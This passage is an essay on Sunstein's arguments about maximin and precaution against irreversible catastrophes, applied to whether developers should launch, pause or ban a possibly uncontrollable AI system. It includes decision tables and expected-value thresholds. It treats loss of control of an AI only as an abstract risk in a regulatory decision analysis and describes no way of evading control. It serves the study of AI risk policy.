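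Critics of Rawls, mostly economists, said that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. She would turn down an option almost certain to be wonderful for one certain to be nearly terrible. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes she knows the probabilities. If she doesn't, nobody can accuse her of giving a small probability too much weight.

Other economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that such ignorance exists, because people's choices always imply some probability. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors' choices also imply probabilities, and that this does not make those probabilities a good guide to action. I think he is right, but his answer doesn't show that ignoring probabilities altogether would be any better.

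He gives more weight to the objection that complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can often place a probability within a range, even if they cannot choose a single number, and then check whether the same option is best throughout that range. In the launch example, waiting has the highest expected value when the probability of an uncontrollable system falls within the limits below. The developers should launch now if the probability is under the lower limit and never launch if it is above the upper one.

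| Detection rate s | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 38% |
| 0.75 | 4% | 55% |
| 1 | 3% | 100% |

If s is 0.1 or lower, waiting is never the only best choice. But if tests catch half of uncontrollable systems, people who put the danger at 10% and people who put it at 35% should both wait, and neither group needs maximin to justify it. People who think doom is almost certain are above the upper limit unless the tests are nearly perfect, so they should want a ban.

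Sunstein gives another reason to limit the use of maximin. A society might face twenty possible catastrophes with unknown odds and many lesser disasters, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for the likely disasters. In another article, *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, but allows for exceptions.

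He ends up recommending that regulators make a rough comparison without probabilities, asking how much worse the worst outcome is under one option than under another, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Maximin makes most sense when the difference between the worst outcomes is large, the possible gains are similar and the precaution is not extremely costly. He adds that people may reasonably take strong protective measures against a catastrophe with unknown odds if it would be imprudent to wait and learn.

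That last condition matters for AI. Waiting to act on climate change may do harm, since emissions continue in the meantime. In the launch example, holding back the system is itself protective, and the developers can learn while they wait. Sunstein's argument therefore supports refusing to launch now much more clearly than it supports refusing to launch after good tests. If the tests reveal nothing, the developers must choose between risking a loss of 300 and giving up the chance to gain 100. His questions then tend to favor never launching, unless the gain matters far more to people than these numbers imply.

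### What the size of the loss decides

Sunstein's earlier work treated irreversible harm and catastrophic harm as separate problems. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* pairs the principle of paying to keep options open with a second principle for catastrophes, which calls for special precautions against the worst case. An uncontrollable AI system would be both irreversible and catastrophic, so the two principles are easy to confuse.

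We can separate them by changing one feature of the launch example at a time. The first row of the table uses tests that catch 75% of uncontrollable systems.

| What changes | Expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret | Risk-weighted (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | wait | never launch | wait | wait |
| The tests reveal nothing | launch now | never launch | never launch | never launch |
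| Nobody can lift the pause | launch now | never launch | never launch | never launch |
| Developers can withdraw the system before it does harm | launch now | all tie | launch now | launch now |
| The loss is 30 | launch now | never launch | wait | wait |
| The loss is 1,000 | wait | never launch | never launch | never launch |

By expected value, the developers wait only because they can learn during the pause, can lift it and cannot undo the launch. If any of these were not true, they would launch now. Economists have studied this asymmetry since 1974. It justifies waiting here as long as the possible loss is large enough to make the tests worth the delay.

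Under maximin, the asymmetry does not explain why the developers refuse to launch. They refuse whether or not they can lift the pause and whether or not the tests teach them anything. They would also refuse if they could withdraw the system completely after it had done a little temporary harm. The fourth row is a tie because the developers can withdraw the system before it does any harm, so no choice has a bad outcome. Irreversibility matters under maximin only if it makes an option's worst outcome worse than those of the alternatives.

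The regret and risk-weighted rules fall between the two. With a loss of 300, a developer who follows either rule would refuse to launch even if the choice were now or never, because the loss is so large. But she may prefer a pause to a ban, because she can learn during a pause and then lift it. Irreversibility and learning therefore explain why she might agree to launch later, but not why she refuses today.

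Maximising expected value can also lead to a ban if the loss is large enough. Suppose an uncontrollable launch causes a loss of L, and tests catch a share s of uncontrollable systems. Waiting for the tests is then better than launching now when L is above 40/s, and better than never launching when L is below 360/(1 − s). If s is 0.75, the developers should launch now if L is below about 53, wait if it is between 53 and 1,440, and never launch if it is higher. Above 1,440, they would shelve the system even if it passed, so the tests would have no quasi-option value.

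Sunstein makes a similar point in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), basing precaution against catastrophes partly on people's failure to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Someone who thinks an uncontrollable launch would be 360 times as bad as a successful one would be good needs no special rule to justify caution. By expected value alone, she should launch a system that has passed its tests only if the tests miss fewer than one in a hundred uncontrollable systems. If she thinks the loss is ten times larger still, the limit is one in a thousand. For losses of that size, the practical difference between expected value and maximin is that she would accept very good tests, while a follower of maximin would accept only perfect ones.
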